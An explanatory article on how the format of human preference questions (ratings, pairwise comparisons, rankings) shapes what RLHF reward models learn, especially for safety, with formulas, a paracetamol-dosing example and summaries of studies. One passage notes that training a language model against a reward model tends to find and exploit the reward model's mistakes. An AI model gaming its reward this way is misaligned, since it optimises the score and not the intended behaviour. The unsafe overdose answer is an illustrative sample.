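# How the design of preference elicitation shapes what reward models learn

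## What raters are asked and how a reward model uses the answer

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a request and a response and returns a number, which is higher for better responses. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these numbers to train a language model or to pick the best of several outputs. The reward model learns from raters, usually paid workers, who read responses and answer a question about them. Practitioners call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and use it where no program can check whether an answer is right, as with the tone of a letter or the safety of medical advice.

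Raters may be asked to score one response on a scale, choose between two, or rank a whole set. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists the answer format among the choices designers must make, and points to considerable survey research in which small changes in wording shift the answers. Any part of a rater's opinion that the format can't record never reaches the reward model. This loss may be slight for matters of style, but it is more serious for safety, where a developer may want to know how bad a response is and whether it is acceptable at all, as well as which of two responses is better.

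### One request, five formats

Suppose a user took a dose of paracetamol an hour ago, still has a headache, and asks whether to take more. Response A tells the user to wait until the interval printed on the packet has passed and to see a pharmacist if the pain continues. Response B says that one more tablet now should be fine. Response C says to keep taking tablets until the pain stops, which could destroy the user's liver. A is safe, B mildly unsafe and C seriously unsafe. An imaginary rater might answer as follows, with both rating scales running from "clearly unacceptable" to "clearly acceptable".

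| Format | The rater's answers | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 5 | A 5, B 3, C 1 | Differences among responses that share a number |
| Rating, 0 to 100 | A 94, B 48, C 3 | Whether the rater would give the same numbers again |
| Comparison | A over B, A over C, B over C | How far apart the responses are, and whether any is acceptable |
| Graded comparison | A better than B, B better than C, A much better than C | Whether any is acceptable |
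| Full ranking | A, then B, then C | The same as for comparisons |

The five-point rating separates these three responses, but a fourth response that told the user to take the tablets with whisky would be worse than C and still get a 1, the lowest rating. On the 0 to 100 scale, the rater could give it a 0 or a 2, but would have to choose between numbers that may not mean much to them.

A full ranking of three responses gives three pairwise comparisons, and a full ranking of six gives fifteen. In many collections, the rater sees only two responses to each request. If those two are B and C, and the rater prefers B, the dataset records "B over C" and labels B the "chosen" response. The entry would be the same if B had been excellent and C merely dull.

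Graded comparisons record some of the information that a bare comparison loses. For the NVIDIA dataset described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters first scored each of two responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Then they chose among six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked neither response as valid. The scale omitted a tie to stop raters from staying neutral. Other designs allow one. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's 2026 course on RLHF shows a five-point comparison scale with a tie in the middle, alongside the eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used for its early Claude models. Lambert calls these Likert scales, but other researchers use that name for 1 to 5 ratings of a single response, so the term alone does not identify which question the raters answered.

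### Ordinal and cardinal information

Comparisons and rankings are ordinal, which means they give only an order, like finishing positions in a race. Cardinal information, like finishing times, also gives the size of the differences. Ratings are harder to classify. A Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences says that they carry cardinal information but have calibration problems, because one rater's 3 may be another's 4. Wang and colleagues call ratings of this kind ordinal. Both descriptions have some merit. A rater who gives responses A, B and C scores of 5, 3 and 1 has put them in order, but whether the rater considers the drop from A to B as large as the drop from B to C depends on how that person uses the scale, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

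Severity is how harmful a response or request is, and it is the cardinal quantity that matters most for safety. C is more severe than B. A borderline case, by contrast, is an item near the line between acceptable and harmful, on which raters often disagree. B could well be borderline. An ordinary adult dose of paracetamol is one or two tablets, so a second tablet would do no harm to a user who had taken one, and a rater who thought of that user might judge the response acceptable.

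If 60 percent of raters call a response harmful, the developer can record either the label "harmful" or the figure 0.6, and Coyne discusses when each is appropriate. The figure measures agreement among raters, but it can easily be mistaken for a moderate degree of harm. The same 0.6 could result from a grave danger that four in ten raters failed to notice or a trivial one that four in ten excused.

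### From the answers to a score

Several people usually judge the same item, so the first step after collection is to combine their answers. In HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five raters judged each pair. Wang and colleagues averaged the three answers closest to one another and rounded the result to a whole number. If those three answers spanned more than two points, they dropped the pair. For example, among answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they dropped that pair. This rule removed about a tenth of the pairs. They also excluded the 22 percent of pairs whose average rounded to zero. These are reasonable ways to remove noise, but they also remove many of the items on which people disagreed.

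A reward model usually starts as a language model. A developer replaces the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The rest of the network turns the request and response into a long list of numbers (8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and the new layer takes a weighted sum of the list. Training adjusts the network to minimize a quantity called the loss. The format of the raters' answers determines which loss the developer uses.

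For comparisons the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers one response depend on the difference between the two scores:

chance of the choice = σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

In these formulas, x is the request, r(x, chosen) is the reward model's score for the response the rater preferred, and r(x, rejected) is its score for the other response. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm.

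Suppose the rater preferred B to C, and the reward model currently scores B at 0.4 and C at −0.6. The difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the rater had preferred C, the difference would be −1, σ(−1) would be 0.27, and the loss would be 1.31, so training would push the two scores strongly towards the opposite order. Adding 5 to both scores, which makes B 5.4 and C 4.4, leaves the difference at 1 and the loss at 0.31. The reward model therefore fits the rater's answer equally well whether it scores these two unsafe responses near zero or far above it.

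That is a general property of the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states as a proposition that shifting all the scores for one request by the same amount leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The book therefore advises against reading the raw score of such a model as an absolute utility. Liu and colleagues make the same point in statistical terms, noting that comparisons can identify only differences in reward.

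For ratings the usual loss is squared error, and a model trained this way is a regression reward model:

loss = ( r(x, y) − s )²

Here y is a single response, r(x, y) is its score from the reward model, and s is the rater's rating. The imaginary rater gave B a 3 and C a 1. If the reward model predicts 3.6 and 2.2, the two losses are 0.6² = 0.36 and 1.2² = 1.44, with an average of 0.90. Adding 5 to both predictions doesn't change the difference between B and C, but it raises the average loss to 34.9. Squared error therefore ties the score to the rater's scale and to the rater's habits in using it, because the model has to match the ratings themselves and not only their order. It also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which assumes the cardinal reading of ratings.

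In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained reward models of both kinds on the same requests and responses, which few public datasets allow. According to Lambert, however, almost everyone trains on comparisons, reduces them to "chosen" and "rejected" for the Bradley-Terry loss, and keeps any ratings separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, attributes this to simplicity and the natural fit between pairs and statistical models of choice. A graded answer such as "much better" therefore often becomes a plain comparison before training, although some developers use margin losses, which let the strength of a preference affect the update.

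### From the score to the language model

Once the reward model works, the developer uses it to train the language model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process tends to find the reward model's mistakes and exploit them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is

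average score − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

where the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and τ sets the weight of the penalty.

Liu and colleagues give the exact solution to this problem. In the ideal trained model, the odds of producing B rather than C equal the starting odds multiplied by e raised to the power (r(B) − r(C))/τ. With τ at 0.5, a score difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of B by about seven, and a difference of 3 multiplies them by about four hundred. An error in the difference therefore has an exponential effect on the odds. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to the same request has no effect, because the constant cancels out.

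Some developers use the reward model without further training, through best-of-N sampling. The language model writes N responses to a request and the system returns the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. If the candidates are B and C, the user gets B. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used alternative, trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so the same limits on what comparisons can convey apply.

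### Order, distance and the line

A reward model for safety might need to rank responses, estimate how much safer one is than another, or locate the line between acceptable and harmful. An elicitation format that works well for one of these tasks may be useless for another.

Every format produces a ranking of responses, though coarse ratings lose some of it. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of the pairs whose two responses had the same helpfulness rating. The field has also been most ready to test whether reward models rank responses correctly. RewardBench, for years the standard test of reward models, has a safety category in which the model must score a refusal of an unsafe request above a response that complies. A model can pass every such item even if its scores don't reflect how bad the compliant response was.

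With ratings, the developer can measure how much better one response is than another by subtracting their scores. With comparisons, a Bradley-Terry model infers the difference from how consistently people choose. If 73 percent of raters prefer B to C, the best-fitting difference is 1, and if 95 percent do, it is 2.9. When raters are unanimous, a larger difference always fits better, and only the rest of the data and the limits of training keep it from growing. A nearly unanimous preference for A over C would reflect the danger to the user's liver. But raters might be just as unanimous in preferring a tidy response to one full of spelling mistakes, and from those choices alone the model would infer the same difference.

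Raters can also report distance more directly. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, surveys several methods. In one, raters move a slider between −1 and 1, going further for a stronger preference. In another, they sort items into tiers such as good, acceptable and dangerous, then compare the gaps, for instance by saying that the step from acceptable to dangerous is twice the step from good to acceptable.

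Those tiers also record whether a response is acceptable, which comparisons alone cannot do. Even if a thousand raters all prefer B to C, B may be unfit to send. A rating can record acceptability if the scale's labels define which scores are acceptable. Otherwise, a 2 for helpfulness may mean only that a response is useless but harmless. Coyne suggests asking raters more directly whether an output is "offensive enough that the system should not be able to produce it". A yes or no answer records whether the response is acceptable in that respect, but not how severe the problem is. The HelpSteer2-Preference option "neither response is valid" is similar, but it covers bad responses of every kind, and Wang and colleagues excluded those answers from the training data.

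The trained language model depends only on score differences within a request, but the line matters whenever someone uses the score by itself. A filter that blocks responses below a threshold needs that threshold to mean the same thing for every request, and so does a best-of-N system that should decline to answer when even the best candidate is harmful. In practice, a high score may convey little. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, uses a public reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. On one set of human comparisons, that model gave high positive scores to both the preferred and the rejected responses. Both may have been good, or the model may simply give high scores to long responses, which were typical of that set. Nothing in the loss rules out the second explanation.

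### Who answers the questions now

Language models now do much of the rating. Coyne describes their replacement of human raters as a major new trend, and the main reason is cost. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated that a human comparison costs about 1.30 dollars, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. They calculated that a comparison whose responses and label both came from language models costs one to two cents. Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where they tried both. On helpfulness, human data overtook synthetic data for two of the three base models, but only once the human budget reached 13,000 dollars. A language model judged the results, and the experiments covered helpfulness and summarisation but not harm.

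Such labels vary in how closely they match human ones. For *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), researchers had a language model relabel about 155,000 comparisons, excluding ties, by users of Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. It agreed with the human choice 68 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. People also often disagree with each other, so 68 percent is better than it may seem. In a small check by Banerjee and colleagues, two human raters agreed on 80 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 60 percent of summaries, and a language-model judge agreed with either rater roughly as often as they agreed with each other.

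Language models did most of the labeling in the largest open collections. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained their reward models on 26 million comparisons. About a million pairs came from a first stage, in which people checked some of the labels and language models produced others using the human ones as examples. The rest came from a second stage with no human raters. The team report that scoring responses one at a time had worked better elsewhere, but they chose comparisons because they found it impractical to hold both people and language models to a shared scoring standard. *Rufus-Air* uses one of the resulting reward models with no new human labels, so it inherits that choice of format.

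People still provide preference data, but the datasets are smaller and more specialised. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) contains 40,476 graded comparisons from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a degree in a relevant subject to judge scientific questions and work experience to judge programming. Anthropic says in the July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but does not describe the questions they answer. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring a response, have become the other main source of supervision where answers cannot be checked.

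The leading companies have not disclosed what share of their data comes from people. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of current practice and names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the best open example of human data with a published method. But HelpSteer3-Preference filtered out requests and responses that looked potentially unsafe before raters saw them, so its 40,476 comparisons contain few, if any, judgments about responses like C.

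## The case for comparisons

Developers who train reward models on comparisons usually rely on the claims that people judge which of two things is better more consistently than they assign numbers, and that they can do so without first agreeing on what the numbers mean. Suppose two raters both think that response A to the paracetamol question is better than B. A lenient rater might score them 5 and 4, and a strict one 4 and 2. If the strict rater sees only A and the lenient one only B, both responses get a 4, even though either rater would have chosen A in a direct comparison.

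### Thurstone's law

The idea comes from psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He began with the fact that people are inconsistent. The same specimen seems a little better on one occasion and a little worse on another, so its apparent excellence varies around a typical value. Thurstone called the size of this variation the discriminal dispersion. In a comparison, a person picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. If two specimens have similar typical values, the weaker one will often win, and if they are far apart, it rarely will. The share of wins therefore reveals the distance:

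S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the specimens' positions on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are their dispersions, and r is the correlation between their fluctuations. x₁₂ is the share of judgments that favour the first specimen, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. In the simplest version, both dispersions equal 1 and the correlation is 0, so the distance S₁ − S₂ is 1.41 times x₁₂. If 73 percent of judgments favour response B over C, x₁₂ is 0.61 and B stands 0.87 units above C. The Bradley-Terry model uses a slightly different curve, which puts B 1 unit above C on its own scale.

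Thurstone had to choose one specimen as the zero point and its dispersion as the unit. He later called the unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but valued the method's "formal checks of internal consistency". For example, the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C should equal the distance from A to C, which a researcher can test by having people compare A with C. Ratings can't be checked this way, because differences between numbers always add up.

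The simplest version can mislead when some items are more ambiguous than others. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone described three specimens with unequal dispersions. Judges would pick the better specimen 71 percent of the time in both the first pair and the last pair, although one gap was 50 percent larger than the other. He also warned that pooling many people's answers is safe only if the group isn't "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements".

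Thurstone's 1927 paper presents a mathematical model of comparison but doesn't test comparisons against direct ratings. Later writers often cite it for more than it showed. *Comparative Separation* (2026), for example, says Thurstone's law established that people are more reliable in comparisons than in direct ratings, a claim that needs evidence from other studies.

### Why early reward models used comparisons

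In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per choice. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a ready formula, using 900 choices that took less than an hour to collect. They chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

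They also tested the two formats without human error, using a program that knew the true reward and supplied either comparisons or exact totals. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards varied greatly in size, which made the totals hard to predict. On Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better. Some of the advantage of comparisons in this work therefore did not come from how people judge.

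For text, the case for comparisons was more practical. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) first used ratings from 1 to 10, in the hope of getting more information per answer. But it was hard to tell careful workers from careless ones. If most scores were 7 or 8, someone could pass the quality checks by always giving a 7 or an 8. Scores also drifted during training as workers adjusted to the changing model's output, so a 7 from the first week might not mean the same as a 7 from the last.

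The team switched to asking for the best of several outputs, but agreement was still modest. On summaries of online posts, two workers made the same choice 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance, and two of the researchers did so 61 percent of the time. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) used pairs, where chance agreement is 50 percent. Its researchers agreed on about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons and 80 percent of the easiest, and on about 95 percent when they had discussed them. Comparisons between similar responses can be very noisy.

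According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, the company chose binary comparisons mainly because they let it collect a wider variety of requests. It gathered more than a million comparisons. This reason for using comparisons would hold even if raters were no more consistent when comparing responses than when rating them.

### The same experts, both formats

Testing the claim about consistency requires the same people to judge the same items both ways. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with Chinese paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. For their PPAINT dataset, they recruited 15 specialists, five each for flower-and-bird, landscape and figure painting, with 50 paintings per category. The specialists judged every painting on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality.

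They first gave 3,750 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. After two days' rest, they saw pairs of paintings from their own category and chose the better one, or a tie, on each quality. They covered 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category, making 45,900 comparisons in total. To give ratings a fair chance, Zhao and colleagues defined the score levels in writing and kept reference paintings for each level available on the screen. The fixed order may have helped the comparisons, though, since the experts had already seen every painting by then.

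To measure agreement, the researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking of the 50 paintings. The ratings gave a ranking directly. For the comparisons, they used Elo, the chess rating system in which the winner of each match takes points from the loser, and takes more for an upset. They then calculated Kendall's W, which is based on the sum of each painting's ranks. When all five experts agree, these sums range from 5 for the best painting to 250 for the worst, and they are closer together when the experts disagree.

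W = 12D / (m²(n³ − n))

Here D is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average, m is the number of experts, and n is the number of paintings. W is 1 for identical rankings and, with five experts, averages 0.2 for random ones. In PPAINT, W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. The overall values correspond to an average correlation between two experts' rankings of 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings.

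The advantage of comparisons could also come from the number of answers. On each quality, an expert rated a painting once but judged it in about 24 comparisons, and averaging more answers removes more noise whatever the format. Zhao and colleagues therefore converted the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs, with the higher-rated painting as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. They measured agreement on individual pairs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level of chance and 1 when everyone agrees. Kappa was 0.373 for the real comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings, and comparisons had the higher value in 12 of the 15 combinations. All five experts agreed on 42 percent of pairs when they compared paintings directly, and on 29 percent when the choices came from converted ratings.

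Volume therefore doesn't fully explain the advantage, and the coarse scale may explain some of it. An expert who scores fifty paintings on a five-point scale must tie at least 225 pairs, and different experts will tie different ones. A finer scale might narrow the gap.

In a second check, Zhao and colleagues varied the number of experts. One expert's comparisons gave a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's, compared with 0.791 for one expert's ratings. Three experts' ratings reached 0.910, which Zhao and colleagues call comparable to a single expert's comparisons. But the panel spent about 108 hours on comparisons and 7 on ratings, so one expert's comparisons took about seven hours on average, while three experts' ratings took less than an hour and a half in total. A developer with a fixed budget might do better to collect more ratings.

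Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since experts can share a mistake. The study's closest thing to an outside check was a set of high, medium and low tiers of overall quality that the experts had agreed on in discussion. When the researchers drew one painting from each tier, the ranking from comparisons matched the tier order 92 percent of the time, and the ranking from ratings matched it 86 percent of the time.

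The experts also used the rating scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one gave a 1 or a 5 in 10 percent of ratings while another did so in 81 percent. The three panels judged different paintings, which may explain some of the range in averages but probably not so large a difference in the use of extreme scores. In the comparisons, some experts never declared a tie, while one did so for about a quarter of the pairs. But this difference distorts a ranking less than a gap of more than a point between experts' average scores distorts a mean.

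### Adding a scale to the order

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons could not relate scores in one category to those in another, because Elo scores have arbitrary units and no expert compared a landscape with a flower-and-bird painting. They used the ratings to put all the scores on one scale.

For each category and quality, they looked for paintings with ratings at levels 2, 3 and 4 on which the experts had disagreed least. They used up to two at each level as anchors. Then they ran the comparisons through Elo 150 times. After each pass they moved every anchor 15 percent of the way towards the position that matched its rating, and the other paintings settled around the anchors according to their wins and losses. Finally, they converted each Elo score, q, to the 1 to 5 scale:

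score = 1 + 4 × σ(aq + b)

The sigmoid σ keeps the result between 1 and 5. The researchers fitted the constants a and b to the anchors from all 15 combinations together, which made scores comparable across categories.

To find out whether the result depended on Elo, they built a second set of scores with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The two sets differed by an average of 0.157 points with anchors and 0.282 without. The two methods produced similar distributions of scores in all 15 combinations with anchors, but in only 8 without them. These figures measure agreement between the methods rather than accuracy, because nobody knows the true score of a painting. Some of the improvement was inevitable, since the anchors pulled both methods towards the same targets.

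Without the anchors, the two methods still ordered the paintings almost identically, with a correlation of 0.999. The comparisons were enough to determine the order, and the ratings were needed only for the scale.

### Smaller differences on text

The closest equivalent for text found a much smaller advantage. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same professional translators judge the same machine translations in three ways. In the first, they saw one translation at a time and marked each error as major or minor, which determined the translation's score. In the second, they marked errors the same way, but with two translations side by side. In the third, they only chose the better of the two or called them about the same. The table shows how well they agreed on which translation was better, measured by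 Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Better translation chosen | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Errors marked, two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

Asking translators only to choose the better translation raised agreement very little, though Song and colleagues estimate that it cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. The agreement figures are all low, partly because the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality. Agreement rose most when translators saw both translations but judged each one separately. They also marked errors that the two translations shared far more consistently, with consistency rising from 27 to 68 percent for Chinese to English. Song and colleagues suspect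 that a bare choice is harder than it looks because the translator has to weigh accuracy against style in a single answer. The result is encouraging for safety because it suggests that raters can benefit from seeing two responses together and still record how serious each one's faults are.

Ratings slightly outperformed comparisons in one recent test on image captions. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 12,485 average ratings and another on the same number of comparisons. The model trained on ratings reproduced the human order slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.811 against 0.800. It had a larger lead, 0.908 against 0.874, on a correlation that also accounts for distances between scores. The researchers derived the comparisons from the ratings, so the test measured what the conversion lost, not how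 reliably people compare.

They also ran a small study with eight people, who answered comparisons faster than ratings. On average, two participants agreed on 95 percent of comparisons, while the correlation between two people's ratings was 0.65. The two figures are different measures on different items, and most of the pairs were easy to compare, with captions about two points or more apart on a five-point scale.

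Other recent figures should be read with similar care. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, report an alpha of 0.578 for judgments of single arguments and 0.86 for comparisons. But the first task asked only whether an argument was political, while the second asked which of two was further left or right, and both figures measure agreement between people and language models. *HEART* (2026), a test of emotional support in conversation, reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.673 alongside 42,000 comparisons. It has no matching ratings, so the figure can't show which format is better. But it is far above the 0.373 for paintings, which suggests that agreement on comparisons depends heavily on what people are comparing.

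### From paintings to safety

PPAINT's result is more relevant to safety than its subject suggests. Comparisons had the largest advantage for overall quality and artistic conception, where the criteria were vaguest, and the smallest for coloration. The criteria for how unsafe a response is are also vague. If specialists with reference paintings on the screen used a five-point scale so differently from one another, crowdworkers with a page of safety guidelines probably will too.

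But the specialists also had the same training, whereas safety raters may disagree about values. Suppose they are split in the way Thurstone warned about, with half thinking that any advice on doses is dangerous and half thinking that withholding it is worse. A response that gives a dose and one that refuses would each win half the comparisons, and his law would put them at the same point on the scale, although no rater considers them equal.

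The closest work on harmful text is *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), which concerns the severity of bias. It recommends comparing every pair of texts in almost all applications, provided resources are not a constraint. A thousand texts would require 499,500 comparisons per rater, and much of the paper therefore covers methods that need fewer. It tests these methods by simulation, so it doesn't show whether people can judge severity reliably.

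For *Llama 2*, Meta collected comparisons for safety as well as helpfulness and excluded every pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. To apply that rule, Meta also needed a judgment of whether each response was safe.

Raters may find it harder to compare severity across requests. A developer could ask them whether response C, which risks liver damage, is worse than a response that helps another user write a fraudulent email. PPAINT's experts never had to make that kind of comparison. The participants in the study by Minni and colleagues did, when they judged which of two captions better fitted its own image, and they agreed well with each other. But they had a single criterion and mostly easy pairs, whereas a rater comparing liver damage with fraud has to weigh two different kinds of harm.

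## The case for ratings

A safety filter needs scores that mean the same thing for every request. A developer who wants to remove the most harmful tenth of a training set needs them too, because the set contains responses to thousands of different requests. Ratings can provide such scores if the scale has defined levels, but no number of comparisons between responses to the same request can.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

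Take any reward model r and add an amount c(x) to all its scores for request x. The amount can be different for every request. The new scores are

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

and the Bradley-Terry loss for a pair depends only on

r′(x, chosen) − r′(x, rejected) = r(x, chosen) + c(x) − r(x, rejected) − c(x) = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to one request leaves the loss on the whole dataset unchanged, because the amount cancels in every pair. With a thousand requests, a developer could shift each request's scores by a different amount and fit the raters' answers equally well.

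Suppose a second user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Response D says to blot the stain and rinse it with cold water. Response E says to scrub it with hot water, which may set the stain but won't hurt anyone. Raters prefer B to C on the paracetamol question and D to E on the carpet question. Two reward models might score the four responses as follows.

| | B: one more tablet | C: tablets until the pain stops | D: blot the stain | E: scrub the stain | Average loss |
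|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Second model | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

The second model adds 3 to both paracetamol scores but has the same loss. If the developer keeps the two highest-scoring responses, those are the carpet answers under the first model and the paracetamol answers under the second, including the one that could destroy the user's liver. A filter that blocks responses scoring below zero would stop C under the first model and nothing under the second. Hiring more raters wouldn't help, because their answers would only make the estimates of the same two differences more precise.

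Ratings remove this freedom. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, a study of how well reward models select responses across requests, split the squared-error loss for a group of responses to one request into two parts:

loss = average of (error − mean error)² + (mean score − mean rating)²

If two responses to a request are rated 3 and 1 and a reward model predicts 3.6 and 2.2, its predictions are too high by 0.9 on average. The mean squared error is the sum of 0.81, the square of that average error, and 0.09, the variance of the errors around it. Adding a constant to both predictions changes only the first part. Training on ratings therefore teaches the model the overall level of the scores for each request as well as the differences between responses.

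### Comparability without labels

In practice, a reward model can't shift each request's scores independently, because it uses the same network for all of them. Its score is a weighted sum of features, and in Liu and colleagues' formula, a comparison affects the weights only through the difference between the two responses' features. For example, one feature might represent advice to exceed a safe limit and another might represent medical topics. The first differs between A and C, so comparing them trains its weight, which will then also lower the score of a response that tells someone to use too much bleach. The second has the same value for every response to the paracetamol question, so comparing those responses doesn't train its weight.

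Regularisation, which discourages extreme solutions, also affects the level of the scores. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) penalised the squares of the scores in two of its three rounds of training, to make training more stable and help the models generalise. If a network could set every score freely, this penalty would centre the scores for each request on zero. With the differences in the example held at 1, B and D would both get 0.5 and C and E would both get −0.5, so advice that endangers someone's liver would score the same as advice that ruins a carpet.

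The levels that emerge can still be useful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had six public reward models score 1,512 responses to 378 requests, and kept the 30 percent of responses that each model scored highest. People had rated the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Random selection would have given an average rating of 2.83, and perfect selection 3.73. The three models trained on comparisons reached about 3.20 to 3.27, and the three trained on ratings about 3.28 to 3.33. This gap is small, and the models also had different training data. But every model lost between 0.36 and 0.48 points, most of its shortfall from perfect selection, by taking too many responses from the wrong requests. Mistakes in ordering responses to the same request accounted for less than 0.06 points.

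The researchers then subtracted a separate baseline for each request, which preserves the order within requests but removes much of the information about level. The selected responses got worse for all six models. The largest drop, 0.33 points, was for a Skywork-Reward-V2 model trained on comparisons. Its levels had therefore contained information, even though its loss did not require them to.

To isolate the effect of the level, they also trained three versions of a small model on groups of four rated responses. All three learned the differences within each group. One also learned the group's correct average rating, one learned averages shuffled among the requests, and one learned no averages. On 1,123 new requests, the larger model with correct averages selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than the version with none. It was slightly worse at ordering responses to the same request,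 with an accuracy of 75.3 percent against 76.1. A developer choosing between them on a standard benchmark would therefore pick the worse one for filtering. These results concern helpfulness. Harm probably varies more from one request to another, since many requests have no dangerous answers, and if so, the missing level would matter more.

Developers can also calibrate the scores after training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra layer that turns scores into probabilities for uses such as safety filters. But a layer that receives only the score can't correct for shifts that differ between requests. With the second model in the table, any threshold that lets D through at 1.5 also lets C through at 2.4. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried calibrators that included each request's baseline and found no clear improvement over the raw scores.

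### Comparing responses to different requests

A developer could instead ask raters to compare responses across requests. Suppose a rater prefers E, the bad carpet advice, to C. The first model scores E 1.1 above C, which gives a loss of 0.29. The second scores it 1.9 below, which gives a loss of 2.04, so the shift that made no difference before now raises the loss. If enough comparisons link the requests, only one constant, added to every score, remains undetermined. Raters could then establish that the worst answer to one request is worse than the worst answer to another. They still couldn't establish that either is acceptable, because the scale's zero would still be arbitrary.

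Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, trained reward models on 40,000 pairs of responses to requests from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. They then used the models to pick the best of many responses to each new request. Pairing responses to different requests produced better reward models than pairing responses to the same request. The advantage was largest when the responses to each request were similar in quality, since comparing near-equal responses provides little information.

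That test used only the order within a request, so the gain came from more informative pairs, not from a common level across requests. The labels also came from another reward model with artificial noise added. Comparing across requests was no harder for this simulated rater than comparing within one, but it may be harder for a person weighing liver damage against fraud.

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) avoided that difficulty with generated videos. Their raters judged one video at a time, passing or failing it on a specific quality, such as whether the motion was physically plausible. Because the standard for a pass was shared, raters never had to compare unlike videos. The researchers then paired passes with fails, including videos made from different requests, and counted the pass as the winner of each pair. The resulting reward model performed about as well as one trained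 on pairs from the same request, and it could also learn from requests with only one video.

### Marking the line

Some designs add information about acceptability directly. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let raters reject all the responses on offer. They give this choice a score of zero, so the score of any response is

R(x, y) = log( chance of choosing y / chance of rejecting all )

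If 30 percent of raters choose B, 10 percent choose C and 60 percent reject both, B gets log(0.3/0.6) = −0.69 and C gets −1.79. B scores higher, but both are unacceptable because their scores are below zero. When every response scores below zero, a best-of-N system can decline to answer instead of returning the least bad one. In a test on the sentiment of film reviews, the method cut the number of unacceptable outputs by 70 percent. However, the zero threshold depends on what raters would reject for that request, and they may reject a response for being useless as well as for being dangerous.

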